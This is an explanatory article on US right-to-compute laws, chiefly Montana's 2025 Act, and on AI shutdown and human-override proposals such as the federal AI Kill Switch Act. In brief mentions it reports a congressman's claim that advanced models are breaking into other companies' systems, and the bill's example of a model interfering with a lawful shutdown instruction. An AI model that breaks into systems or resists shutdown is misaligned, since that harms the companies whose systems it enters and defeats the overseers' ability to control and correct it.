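# The right to run AI on one's own computers and laws requiring AI shutdown

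## What running AI locally and shutting AI down mean

A right to compute is a legal protection against government restrictions on owning and lawfully using computers, software and artificial intelligence (AI). Montana enacted the first US law of that name in April 2025, and legislators in Ohio, South Carolina, New Hampshire and elsewhere have proposed similar ones. Other lawmakers want a shutdown requirement, a legal duty to be able to stop an AI system or regain control of it. California's legislature passed a bill imposing this duty for the largest models in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Two members of Congress introduced a federal version in July 2026. The two kinds of law can conflict because one protects a person's use of a computer and the other could require an off switch for the AI running on it.

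Right-to-compute laws protect "computational resources", a broad term. The *Right to Compute Act*, a template bill for state legislators from the American Legislative Exchange Council, lists hardware, software, algorithms, machine learning, platforms and services. That covers both a teenager's laptop and a technology company's data centre. Critics warn that large corporations could benefit most, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. Shutdown proposals apply to far fewer people, and mostly not to owners of home computers.

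### Where a model runs and who holds its weights

A current AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model performs well. A much smaller program uses the weights to turn an input into an output, a step called inference. A computer has to hold the weights in memory and do the arithmetic, and whoever controls that computer can stop the model.

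Most people use AI through a hosted service. They type a question into an app, the text travels to a data centre, and the company's machines run the model and send back an answer. The user never has the weights. The company can slow the service down, close one account or withdraw the model from everyone at once.

Running AI locally means running a model on hardware the user owns or controls, such as a gaming PC or a small server. Once the weights are on the disk, the model needs no internet connection, and the organisation that trained it has no routine way of knowing that it is in use. The owner can turn the machine off by unplugging it, but no one else has access to an off switch. A common middle case between hosted and local use is renting a machine in a data centre and loading a model onto it. The renter chooses the model and controls what it does, but the data centre's owner can still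 cut the power.

Local running is possible only if the user can get the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights and sells access. "Open" describes the release of the file and not the place where the model runs, so a company can perfectly well offer an open-weight model as a hosted service. (Many writers say "open-source" for the same thing, although strictly that term asks for more than the weights, such as the code used in training.)

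Supporters of right-to-compute laws and supporters of shutdown laws tend to have different machines in mind. Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for right-to-compute laws, use as their first example of an infringement a family whose home server or local AI system is "too powerful to run without special approval". They also worry that limits on computing could leave people dependent on large cloud providers. Representative Ted Lieu, the California Democrat behind the federal shutdown bill, was talking about hosted systems when he pressed for its passage in August 2026. He argues in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the bill is urgent because advanced closed-weight models are already breaking into other companies' systems.

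### What "kill switch" refers to

Statutes and bills assign duties by role. The developer is whoever trains a model. The deployer is whoever puts an AI system to use, such as a power company that runs its plant with one. A company that sells access to its own model is often both. The data-centre operator owns the machines and may have no part in training or use. The device owner is the person with the computer at home. Someone who runs a downloaded model on that computer is a deployer in the ordinary sense, but these bills were not really written for deployers of that kind.

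The phrase "kill switch" covers several legal arrangements that bind different people. In the plainest sense, it means a duty to be able to stop a system. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would direct the Department of Homeland Security to make rules requiring certain companies to build and maintain the technical means to stop a model's inference, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. This duty alone does not specify when to use them.

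The bill covers a company if it operates an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing, offers that system to others through a hosted service or a programming interface, and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The sponsors' summary, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, uses the term "covered developers", but the bill's definition is based on operating a model and selling access to it, and does not mention training one. A firm that hosts a large model trained by somebody else could therefore also be covered.

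Human override, a narrower demand, means taking control of a facility back from an AI system, whether or not anyone switches the system off. Montana's right-to-compute bill began with such a duty for critical infrastructure, meaning sites such as power plants and water systems that a statute lists as vital to the public. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, quotes the clause in *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The clause required a deployer to be able to take the AI system off the controls and "revert to human control" without unreasonable delay.

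If a water utility let an AI system control its pumps, meeting a duty like Montana's would require a way to stop the system's commands from reaching the pumps, pumps that staff can operate by hand, and staff who still know how. The model itself could keep running, perhaps in a data centre in another state. The duty falls on the deployer, in this case the utility, because the developer usually has no access to the pumps.

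People easily confuse the two duties. MultiState describes the Montana clause as a requirement to be able to perform "a full shutdown" of the AI system, although the words it quotes require only control of the infrastructure. Legislators deleted the clause before the bill passed, yet the one-line summary in LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025), an entry in a widely used legislative database, still describes the act as "requiring shutdowns". The Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank that wants its state to copy Montana, also lists a shutdown mechanism among the law's requirements.

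A shutdown order is a government command to stop or restrict a particular AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act would create the power to issue such orders alongside the duty. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a serious incident had occurred, such as a model interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, the Secretary could order the company to act in proportion to the danger, up to a complete shutdown. Defying the order could cost the company as much as $20 million a day. The order would apply to the same large operators as the duty, but the government would decide whether to stop the model.

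A legislature could require companies to build a means of shutting down their models but leave each company to decide when to use it. If it instead gave officials the power to order a shutdown without requiring companies to prepare for one, a company might receive an order it had no means of obeying. The two measures raise different objections, and an engineer may accept the requirement to build an off switch but distrust an official with the power to order its use.

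Shutdown duties fall on data centres less often. California's vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines that certain customers were using, in addition to the duty it placed on developers. The federal bill covers whoever operates the model and sells access, which does not obviously include a company that rents out computers. As for device owners, the bill exempts anyone who operates a system, or offers it to others, only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

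### How strict scrutiny works

Montana's law allows restrictions on computing but makes them hard to justify. Any restriction on the lawful private use of computational resources must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a ...", according to the statute as quoted by Gizmodo. Lawyers call this strict scrutiny. It is the hardest test that American courts apply to a law, and they generally reserve it for the most basic rights, such as freedom of speech. MultiState notes that it puts the burden of proof on the government and is very difficult to satisfy.

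In a hypothetical case, a town receives complaints about the fans on a resident's home server, which runs a local AI model overnight. The council then bans all households from running a computer that draws more than 1,000 watts between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. The resident sues, and the state's courts apply the same test as Montana's.

The court first asks whether the rule restricts a lawful use of computational resources. It does here, though the protection would not apply if the resident were using the server to commit fraud. The town must then state its purpose and persuade the court that the purpose is compelling, meaning important enough to justify restricting a fundamental right. Protecting people's sleep and health might qualify, but preserving the look of the street would not. Legislators can settle part of this argument in advance. The Ohio General Assembly's pending *Ohio Right to Compute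 Act* lists several interests that count as compelling, including remedying public nuisances connected with computing infrastructure.

Next, the town must show evidence that the ban is necessary, and one noisy house is weak evidence for a rule that binds every house. Finally, the ban must be narrowly tailored, meaning that it restricts no more than its purpose requires. The ban covers a silent water-cooled machine but not a small server with a loud fan. A noise limit measured at the property line would protect the neighbours just as well without restricting quiet computers, so the ban very probably fails. If the evidence on any of these points were evenly balanced, the town would lose, because it has the burden of proof.

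In a state without a right to compute, the same ban would ordinarily face rational-basis review, the test American courts use for economic regulation. The court asks only whether the rule is reasonably connected to a legitimate purpose. The resident must show that it isn't, and the court may uphold the ban for a reason the council never gave. The ban would survive, though clumsy, because quiet nights are a legitimate purpose and powerful computers often have loud fans. The leading example is *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), in which the US Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. The Court accepted that the law might be needless and wasteful in many cases, but said that was for the legislature to weigh.

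A right to compute matters in practice mostly because it changes the legal test in this way. It is weaker than the right to free speech, though, because the Constitution protects speech, while Montana's right to compute is in an ordinary statute that a later legislature can amend or repeal. A shutdown requirement would also start from a stronger position than the town's ban, because the safety of a water supply is a far stronger interest than a quiet night. The harder argument would probably be over whether the requirement is tailored closely enough to that interest.

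### The laws and proposals in December 2026

Among the right-to-compute measures in the table below, only Montana's and Arizona's have become law, and Arizona's is much narrower. Of the others, only Ohio's bill is still pending. A House committee approved an amended version on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025). The Ohio House's page, *House Bill 392*, shows no vote by the full House, and the bill lapses when the two-year session closes at the end of December.

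New Hampshire's statutory bill got further. The docket in the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026) records a 15–0 committee vote and passage by the House in March. In May the Senate sent the bill to interim study, which ended its progress for the session. Neither the South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2026) nor LegiPlex's tracker entry, *South Carolina House Bill H4657* (2026), shows any step after the bill's introduction in January.

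The federal shutdown bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January. California's SB 53 was the first state law to set safety and reporting duties for developers of the most advanced models, and New York's law was the second, according to LexisNexis' *NY’s New AI Safety Bill & More* (2025). A newer California bill would limit the building of stronger models. It was introduced on 7 December 2026, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

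| Law or proposal | Year | Status | Protects computing? | Requires or permits shutdown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana SB 212 | 2025 | Law | Yes, with strict scrutiny | No; requires a written risk management policy for AI-run critical infrastructure |
| Arizona HB 2342 | 2025 | Law | Only at home, against local governments | No |
| Ohio HB 392 | 2025 | Through House committee; no floor vote | Yes, against state agencies and local governments | No; requires a risk management policy |
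| South Carolina H. 4657 | 2026 | Never left committee | Yes, with strict scrutiny | LegiPlex lists only a risk management policy |
| New Hampshire CACR 6 (constitutional amendment) | 2025 | Defeated in the House | Yes | No |
| New Hampshire HB 1124 | 2026 | Passed the House; Senate sent it to interim study | Yes, with strict scrutiny | Barkley and Chinault mention no such duty |
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | Vetoed | No | Yes, for developers of the largest models and some data centres |
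| California SB 53 | 2025 | Law | No | No; sets safety and reporting duties |
| California Keeping Human Control of AI Act | 2026 | Introduced | No | Would cap the computing used to build stronger models |
| Federal AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | 2026 | In House committee | No, but exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use | Yes, both a duty to be able to stop and a power to order it |

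## Montana's Right to Compute Act: what the right covers

Governor Greg Gianforte signed Montana's Right to Compute Act on 16 April 2025, and it took effect that day. One sentence creates the right, and about two pages of definitions determine what counts as computing, which public bodies must respect the right, and which reasons justify overriding it. The Act is now sections 2-10-201 to 2-10-207 of the Montana Code. A company used it to sue the city of Missoula in November 2026, but there appears to be no court ruling or attorney general's opinion on its meaning so far.

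### Origins in cryptocurrency mining

The Act's sponsor, Republican state senator Daniel Zolnikov, had already won protection for cryptocurrency mining. Miners run computers day and night to process transactions in currencies such as Bitcoin, and earn new coins in return. The machines use a lot of electricity and have loud fans, so they attract local restrictions. Zolnikov complained of discrimination against miners "at the local level" in Blockworks' *Montana Crypto Mining Bill Passes House, Headed to Governor’s Desk*, which also gives the House vote on his bill to protect them, Senate Bill 178, as 64–35. The bill became law on 2 May 2023, according to Montana Free Press' *2023 Capitol Tracker* (2023).

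The 2023 law consists mostly of specific prohibitions. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Right to mine digital assets*, a city or county may not impose requirements on a mining business that it does not also impose on data centres. It may not keep miners out of industrial zones or prevent mining at home except through existing noise ordinances. Any business already mining on 2 May 2023 may continue even if the zoning later changes. A companion section, Montana Code Annotated's *Digital asset mining ratemaking* (2023), bars the utility commission from creating an electricity rate class that unduly discriminates against miners. Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 178* (2023) also covered taxes on cryptocurrency payments and the status of digital assets as personal property.

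A city attorney can check a draft ordinance against those prohibitions fairly quickly. But the first only guarantees miners the same treatment as data centres, so a city could still restrict mining businesses outside industrial zones if it restricted data centres equally. The 2025 Act protects nearly every kind of computing, including data centres. It uses a general test instead of a list of forbidden rules, which leaves much more to argue about in court.

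Legislative staff began drafting the new bill in September 2024. The Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank, backed it. Its policy director, Tanner Avery, presented the bill as a protection for property and free expression in Mountain States Policy Center's *Montana sets the pace with the Right to Compute Act*, and also predicted that it would make Montana "a world-class destination for AI and Data Center investment". Senator Zolnikov also talked about business, saying in remarks quoted by MultiState that other states were regulating AI out of "fear-mongering" and that the result was unfair to companies. The Act protects hobbyists, but its supporters were trying to attract a large industry from the start.

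The bill passed the Senate 50–0 and a House committee 20–0, with all eight Democrats on the committee in favour. A week later the full House approved it 61–38. *2025 Capitol Tracker* (Olness and Dietrich, 2025) shows that every Republican who voted supported it and all but three Democrats opposed it. The House had not amended the text since the committee vote, so something other than the wording must have changed the Democrats' minds. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* describes the votes as strongly bipartisan, which is misleading for the House, though accurate for the Senate.

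### The finding and the right

The preamble to the enrolled bill, the final text that both chambers approved, mostly praises computing and warns that governments are proposing "far-reaching restrictions" on its private use. One paragraph, however, acknowledges that technology industry leaders fear some uses of powerful computers could endanger public health and safety. Although a preamble creates no rights or duties, a court may consult it when the rest of a law is unclear, and this paragraph would help a government defend a safety rule.

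The law proper starts with the legislature's finding that two rights in Article II of Montana's constitution include "the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use technological tools. Section 3 protects acquiring and possessing property, and section 7 protects freedom of expression. The reasoning is presumably that a computer is property and people use it to write, publish and make things, so a restriction on computers can restrict both rights.

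The legislature's finding does not amend Montana's constitution, because amendments require a vote of the people. It also does not bind the courts, which decide what the constitution protects. If the Montana Supreme Court agreed with the finding, the right to compute would bind future legislatures, which could not remove it by repealing the Act. Otherwise, the Act would still bind cities and state agencies, but only as an ordinary statute.

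The sentence that protects property in the Montana Constitution's *Inalienable rights* (2025) also guarantees "the right to a clean and healthful environment", and the next sentence attaches corresponding responsibilities to these rights. In *Held v. Montana* (2024), the state's Supreme Court relied on the environmental right to strike down a law that kept greenhouse gas emissions out of environmental reviews. Someone living next to a proposed data centre could therefore have a constitutional argument too, and a stronger one than the computer owner's, because the court has already enforced the environmental right.

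Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) establishes the right to compute. It applies strict scrutiny to state or local rules that limit people's private ownership of computational resources, or their use of them "for lawful purposes". The government has to justify any such restriction, such as a town's ban on overnight servers.

The sentence, however, contains an ambiguous clause, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". The clause could describe all restrictions on computing, in which case every one of them faces strict scrutiny. Or it could be a condition, in which case a challenger must first show that the particular restriction infringes property or expression, and a rule about the hours when a server may run might not. The broader reading seems better, because Montana Code Annotated's *Legislative findings* (2025) applies the same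 test to "any restrictions" on private computing, without that clause. But a city defending an ordinance has good reason to argue for the narrower reading.

A court would very probably find that the Act protects companies, although the word "citizens'" raises a similar doubt about them because a company is not a citizen in ordinary speech. The definitions refer to the "owner" of computational resources without limiting owners to human beings. They also make special provision for nuisances from data centres, which would be pointless if the right protected only people at home. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that supports such laws, takes the Act to protect organisations as well as individuals.

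The right covers only "lawful purposes", so someone who uses a local model to write fraudulent emails cannot use the Act to escape a fraud charge. But the phrase cannot exclude everything that any law forbids, because then a town could defeat the right by outlawing home servers and arguing that running one was now unlawful. The sensible reading is that the purpose must be lawful apart from the rule being challenged. A state law that makes a particular use of AI a crime would still be a hard case. The state could argue that the use falls outside the right, while a defendant could argue that the new crime is a restriction that must pass strict scrutiny.

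### Which tools and which rules

The term "computational resources" covers almost anything that handles information. Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) defines it as any tool, technology, system or infrastructure that facilitates computing, or the storage, transmission or use of data. The listed examples range from hardware and sensors to cryptography and quantum applications. The definition covers phones, downloaded AI models, encrypted messaging apps and data centres, and it also includes analogue tools such as slide rules. Because it is so broad, lawyers will seldom have much room to dispute whether something qualifies.

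The definition of "government actions" leaves more to dispute. It includes laws, ordinances, permits, tests, conditions and administrative practices. A county that required a permit for large home servers would need to justify the requirement even if it intended to grant every application. To be covered, a rule must restrict "the common or intended use" of the resource by its owner or the owner's "invitees". In property law, an invitee is someone an owner invites onto the premises. Here the word presumably includes a customer who rents time on somebody else's server, so a data-centre company and its customers could both have a claim.

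The definition makes no exception for general rules, such as fire codes, that affect computers only incidentally. A town's limit on the number of large batteries in a garage, for example, might prevent a resident from giving a home server backup power. The resident could argue that the limit restricts a common use of the server, and the town would reply that it had regulated batteries. If courts accepted the resident's argument, many ordinary building and electrical rules would face strict scrutiny, and judges usually look for ways to avoid such a result.

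A "government entity" is any part of state or local government, including counties, cities and other political subdivisions. That probably includes public school districts, so a district that banned pupils from using AI on their own laptops might have to defend the ban. A private school would not have to, because it is not a government entity. For the same reason, an employer can forbid staff to install AI models on their computers, a landlord can ban mining machines in a lease, and an AI company can close a customer's account.

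The definition also excludes the federal government. A separate section provides that the Act does not override federal law, which no state law can do. Montanans therefore cannot use the Act to challenge federal limits on chip exports or a federal order to an AI company. Another section preserves patent, copyright, trademark and trade-secret law. If someone stole a company's unreleased model weights and shared them, the company could still sue a Montanan who ran the copy at home.

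### Reasons that can justify a restriction

The Act names four compelling interests:

- making sure that a critical infrastructure facility under the control of an AI system develops a risk management policy (the facility's own duty to write one replaced a shutdown requirement in the original bill);
- addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who distributes deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content while knowing what it is;
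- preventing or stopping common law nuisances from physical data-centre infrastructure.

The definition "includes but is not limited to" these four interests, so a court can accept others if they are "of the highest order in protecting the public". Preventing an AI-assisted attack on a hospital would surely qualify, but attracting more desirable businesses to an industrial park would not.

Zolnikov's original bill, Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025), required the government's interest to be one "in public health or safety". The enacted version lacks those words, which makes it easier for governments to justify restrictions aimed at fraud, since much fraud threatens neither. The Mountain States Policy Center's article on the Act nonetheless quotes the limit as though it were law. The article also describes "a clear and bright line" between harmless computing and computing that hurts others,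 but the enacted text provides a test whose outcome depends on the evidence in each case.

The nuisance interest is narrower than it may look. A common law nuisance is an unreasonable interference with other people's use of their land or with the public's health or comfort, such as a constant roar from cooling fans. Rising electricity rates usually don't qualify, and heavy water use often doesn't either. A county that wanted to limit a data centre for those reasons would have to persuade a judge that, for example, protecting the water supply belongs on the list of interests even though the legislature left it off. That seems quite possible for a town short of drinking water, but it is harder for a county worried about modest increases in power bills.

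Montana's definition of a compelling interest also includes a test of means, since an interest qualifies only if it "cannot be achieved through less restrictive means". Under strict scrutiny, courts normally judge the importance of a law's purpose separately from how well the law fits that purpose. Read literally, the definition would have the odd result that protecting children from deepfakes stops being a compelling interest as soon as someone thinks of a less restrictive way to do it. A court would more likely treat the phrase as part of a strict tailoring test, so a challenger who can point to a less restrictive rule that would work just as well should win.

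It is less clear how this applies to the four named interests. The more natural reading is that by naming an interest, the legislature settled that it is important, but a city must still prove that its particular rule is necessary. A limit on fan noise at the property line would then survive easily, but a ban on every data centre in the county, defended only as a way to prevent noise, would probably fail. A city could argue that by naming nuisances, the legislature had also decided that there is no less restrictive way to deal with them, but that goes too far.

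### Who can enforce it

The Act has no enforcement section. It does not specify who may sue, how soon they must sue or what remedies a court should grant, and it sets no penalty for a city that ignores the right. By contrast, a part of the state's disaster law, Montana Code Annotated's *Claims or defense against state action* (2023), lets people raise a violation as a claim or defence and seek a declaration of rights, an injunction, money damages and attorney fees.

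People can still enforce the Act without such a section. Montana's general law on declaratory judgments allows anyone whose rights an ordinance affects to ask a court whether the ordinance is valid. A judge who finds that the ordinance conflicts with the Act can forbid the city to apply it. A person facing a fine could presumably raise the Act as a defence. But the Act does not entitle a winner to damages, and in American courts each side normally pays its own lawyers unless a statute provides otherwise. A hobbyist with a $2,000 computer would often find it cheaper to obey a bad ordinance than to challenge it.

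The Act's place in the code could seem to fill this gap. The code lists it in a chapter called "State agency actions affecting private property", and the bill's instructions to the code's editors state that the chapter's provisions apply to the Act. The older part of the chapter, the Private Property Assessment Act of 1995, concerns "takings", in which the government deprives an owner of property in a way that requires compensation. Agencies must assess the risk of a taking before they act, under the section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Impact Assessment* (2026). If an agency skips the assessment, Montana Code Annotated's *Suit to invalidate state agency action* (2025) lets the affected owner sue and requires the court to award attorney fees if the owner wins.

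This lawsuit would be valuable to a computer owner, but it is a poor match for disputes over computing. It can only challenge a failure to carry out the assessment. For that older part, Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) limits "private property" to real property, meaning land, buildings and water rights, which excludes laptops. It also limits "state agency" to the executive branch of state government, which excludes city councils. The older part deals only with land, water and other environmental matters, and FindLaw's *Purpose* includes the legislature's statement that the part was not meant to expand or diminish constitutional protections for property.

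A data centre owner could use the suit if a state agency attached a costly water condition to a permit without first assessing whether it amounted to a taking, but the owner could have done so before the Right to Compute Act existed. A lawyer might argue that the instruction to apply the whole chapter extends the fee award to every right-to-compute case, but the definitions make that argument unlikely to succeed. Putting the Act in this chapter probably adds little to what a computer owner can do in court.

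### The first disputes

All the disputes reported so far are about data centres, and none involves a person running a model at home. CubCloud AI, a company founded in Missoula, filed the first lawsuit. According to *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations* (Weiss, 2026), the city council had passed an ordinance in October 2026 to stop data centres from expanding within city limits, closing what staff called a "loophole" in the old definition.

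The old rules had allowed computing equipment that took up less than half of a facility, and CubCloud's took up about 20 per cent. The new definition depends on how a business uses its equipment, regardless of how much floor space it takes up, as MATR's *CubCloud AI Challenges Missoula Data Center Zoning Rules* (2026) explains. The 2023 mining law had protected existing mining businesses against this sort of change. The Right to Compute Act has no equivalent provision, so CubCloud has to rely on the general test.

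The company sued on 4 November. Its lawyers come from the Goldwater Institute, an Arizona advocacy group, and are working through the Frontier Institute's Big Sky Legal Project, so an organisation that supported the bill is now helping to enforce it. They argue that the city has no compelling interest and has not tailored its ordinance narrowly. In *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions* (Fairbanks, 2026), Dave Roland of the Goldwater Institute cites the "blanket restrictions" that cover a business like CubCloud as proof that the city was not targeting noise, light or pollution.

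This is a strong argument if strict scrutiny applies, because a city can address noise with a noise limit and size with a size limit that spares small operators. Missoula may do better to argue that strict scrutiny does not apply. It could say that zoning only determines where a business may operate, and so does not restrict the "common or intended use" of its computers. It could also rely on the narrower reading of the clause about property and expression. Either argument, if it succeeded, would put much ordinary zoning outside the Act. City Attorney Ryan Sudbury has promised to defend the ordinance. Council member Kristen Jordan was preparing to propose a two-year moratorium on data centres in heavy industrial zones.

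The Act has affected Yellowstone County without a lawsuit. Quantica Infrastructure's plan for a 5,000-acre data centre at Broadview brought residents to county meetings to complain about water and energy rates, and more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require that two-thirds of county voters approve any such project. County officials were unsure whether the Act allowed them to regulate it at all. "We don't know what we have the power to do," the commission's chair, Mark Morse, said in an interview for *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026). A small government that expects an expensive case under an untested law may decide not to regulate, even where a court would have upheld the rule.

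Missoula County, which is separate from the city, was less hesitant. Its commissioners voted unanimously in July 2026 for a one-year moratorium on data-centre proposals (Amestoy, 2026, *Missoula County approves one-year pause in data center development*). In November they accepted a study of the environmental and safety effects and told staff to draft new zoning rules (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula County moves forward with data center regulations*). A moratorium is at least as blunt as the city's ordinance, but its one-year limit would help the county defend it as a pause for study.

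The legislature meets in January 2027 and could resolve some of this uncertainty sooner than the courts. It could exempt ordinary zoning from the Act or forbid local limits on data centres outright. Josh Slotnick, a Missoula County commissioner, does not expect legislators to help the county. Before the July vote, he said they have "a proud tradition of undoing what Missoula County has done", News From The States reported.

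## Montana's deleted shutdown requirement and the risk policy that replaced it

Montana's Right to Compute Act restrains government, but it also imposes one duty on people who use AI. Anyone who deploys certain AI systems to run a critical infrastructure facility must write a risk management policy, a plan for finding and reducing the system's dangers. The bill Senator Zolnikov introduced in January 2025 went much further by requiring a human override, but a Senate committee removed that requirement a month later.

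### The introduced and enacted clauses

Section 4 of the introduced bill, Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), required a deployer to be able to disable the AI's control over the facility and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. When carrying out "a full shutdown", the deployer had to consider any disruption to the infrastructure. The deployer also needed a risk management policy with a fallback mechanism and a plan for redundancy and mitigation, so that the facility could keep operating without the AI. The deployer had to implement this policy, review it every year and test it.

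The bill required deployers to have the override but did not specify when they had to use it, and it gave no official the power to order its use. The testing requirement gave the override much of its value, because staff who have never run a plant by hand may be unable to do so in an emergency.

The bill did not define "full shutdown", which probably meant ending all of the AI's control over the facility. Its list of compelling interests was even less precise. It included ensuring that AI-controlled facilities "can be shut down", which literally means stopping the facility, such as a power plant, rather than the software.

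As enacted, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) imposes a single duty, with an exception. The deployer must develop a "reasonable" risk management policy that considers the guidance in a recognised framework.

| | Introduced, January 2025 | Enacted, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Any AI system that controls a facility in whole or in part | Only a "critical" AI system that does so |
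| Human override | Deployer must be able to disable the AI's control and revert to human control | No requirement |
| Disruption from a shutdown | Deployer must consider it | No requirement |
| Content of the policy | Fallback mechanism, redundancy and mitigation plan | Whatever is "reasonable" after considering a recognised framework |
| Timing | Applies whenever AI controls the facility | Policy comes after deployment, with no deadline |
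| Review and testing | Annual review, and testing | No requirement |
| Plans made under federal rules | No special treatment | Count as compliance |

The introduced bill therefore already required a risk management policy, and a more demanding one than the committee's version. The committee removed the override and weakened the policy. Its only new requirement for deployers was to consider a published framework.

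### The February 2025 amendment

Zolnikov requested the change, according to the Montana Legislature's marked-up copy of the bill. The amendment replaced all of section 4, added a definition of critical AI and altered the bill's long title, which had included the phrase "shutdown capabilities". The Senate's energy and technology committee approved the amended bill 13–0 on 25 February 2025, according to LegiScan. The floor votes came later, so neither full chamber voted on a version that contained the override.

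The amendment gives no reason for the deletion, and press reports of the hearings and debates do not mention it. Zolnikov spoke mostly about attitudes to technology. In an interview with Murphy (2025) early in the session, Zolnikov rejected bans on AI as "not how an innovative nation works". *Montana Lawmakers Move to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Sagner, 2025) quotes a similar complaint to a committee about "fear of the unknown".

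Zolnikov did support some limits. *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana* (Daily Montanan), which covered the Senate debate three days after the committee vote, quotes the senator as saying, "Let's open the door and then start restricting in a narrow, detailed way." At a House hearing in March, Zolnikov described a right to compute with clearly stated exceptions (Desroches, 2025, *Montana lawmakers consider regulations for artificial intelligence*). This preference for narrow rules may explain why the amendment limited the duty to "critical" AI, but not the loss of the override, since the override already applied only at places such as refineries and waterworks.

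The last sentence of the new wording accepts any plan prepared under federal requirements. Regulated utilities ask for this kind of provision when a state duty would duplicate a federal one, so someone may have complained about the burden on utilities. But the committee could have accepted federal plans and kept the override, so this is at best part of the reason for the deletion.

A general dislike of kill switches is not a good explanation for the deletion either, because a legislator could consistently support both the deleted clause and a kill switch bill passed in the same session. Senate Bill 364, Montana Legislature's *An Act Establishing Kill Switch Laws* (2025), forbids a company that makes, distributes or services someone's personal property from shutting it down remotely without a court order or warrant, with exceptions for matters such as unpaid subscriptions and vehicle safety.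 Owners can claim $10,000 for each violation. The bill protects owners from a switch that somebody else controls, whereas the deleted clause would have required a facility's own operator to have one.

The amendment also rewrote the matching item in the list of compelling interests, which had been to ensure that facilities could be shut down and returned to human control. The amended item is to ensure that facilities develop a risk management policy.

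This could matter if a county required a manual override at every AI-run pumping station and an operator challenged the rule. Under the introduced bill, the county could have relied on a listed interest that matched its purpose almost exactly. Under the Act, it would have to persuade a court to accept safe drinking water as an unlisted interest, which it probably could. The operator would do better to argue that the legislature had already chosen a less restrictive way to deal with the danger, a written policy.

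### Which facilities and AI systems the duty covers

The Act takes its definition of a critical infrastructure facility from a 2021 law on trespass. The list in Montana Code Annotated has 22 categories, including power stations, water treatment works, pump stations, dams, railroad tracks, prisons and cable television lines. Hospitals are not on the list, so even the bill as introduced would not have covered an AI system that controlled a hospital's oxygen supply.

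At a listed facility, the enacted duty applies only if the AI system is "critical", meaning that it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in making one. The Act does not define a consequential decision, as MultiState pointed out when the law passed. In ordinary English the phrase means a decision with important effects, which would surely include choosing how much chlorine to add to a town's drinking water.

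But the phrase also has a technical meaning in laws against discrimination by AI. Colorado's Senate Bill 205, enacted in 2024, used it for decisions about whether someone gets a job, a loan, a home, insurance or a similar benefit, and on what terms. Montana's definition closely resembles Colorado's, including much of its list of exempt software. If a court adopted Colorado's meaning as well, the Montana duty would cover almost nothing, because an AI system that runs a dam does not make decisions of that kind. Courts try to avoid readings that leave a law with almost no effect, so the ordinary meaning should prevail. Still, a deployer that had written no policy could argue that Colorado's meaning applies.

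The enrolled bill's definition of critical AI excludes systems intended for certain minor roles, including performing "a narrow procedural task", improving work a person has already completed, and preparing material for somebody else's assessment. The European Union's AI Act (2024) has similar exemptions and gives clerical examples, such as sorting incoming documents and detecting duplicates. Montana's Act gives no examples, so a supplier could try to describe keeping a reservoir between two levels as a narrow procedural task.

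The Act also exempts many common kinds of software, including spreadsheets, spam filters and cybersecurity technology. Most of these exemptions are harmless, but the one for cybersecurity technology could matter at a power company. A security tool that uses AI to cut suspicious network connections might disconnect a substation's controls by mistake and interrupt the electricity supply, yet the Act would not require the company to have a policy for that tool.

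The exemption for chatbots is harder to apply. It covers technology that communicates in natural language to provide information, make recommendations, answer questions or generate other content. The technology must also be subject to an acceptable use policy (a set of rules for users) that prohibits generating unlawful content. Companies that sell access to chatbots commonly have such rules.

The language models behind chatbots can also operate other software, which complicates the exemption. If a utility connected one to its pump controls and staff gave it instructions in plain English, the utility might claim the exemption because the system communicates in natural language and its supplier forbids unlawful content. The better reading is that the exemption covers systems whose purpose is to inform people, which does not include running pumps. A contrary reading would be strange, because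 a rule against generating unlawful content does not protect against a model that misreads a pressure sensor.

The exemption does not specify who must write the acceptable use policy. A utility running an open-weight model on its own server might rely on conditions in the model's licence. If the licence had none, the utility could presumably write a policy for its own staff.

### What the risk management policy must contain

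A deployer covered by the duty has wide discretion over what its policy says. The Act refers first to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. The guide recommends having ways to override, disengage or deactivate an AI system that is not performing as intended, and making clear who is responsible for using them. A deployer that followed the guide fully would have something close to the deleted override. But the Act only requires a policy that "considers" the guidance, so a deployer could consider the recommendation and reject it, as long as its policy was still reasonable.

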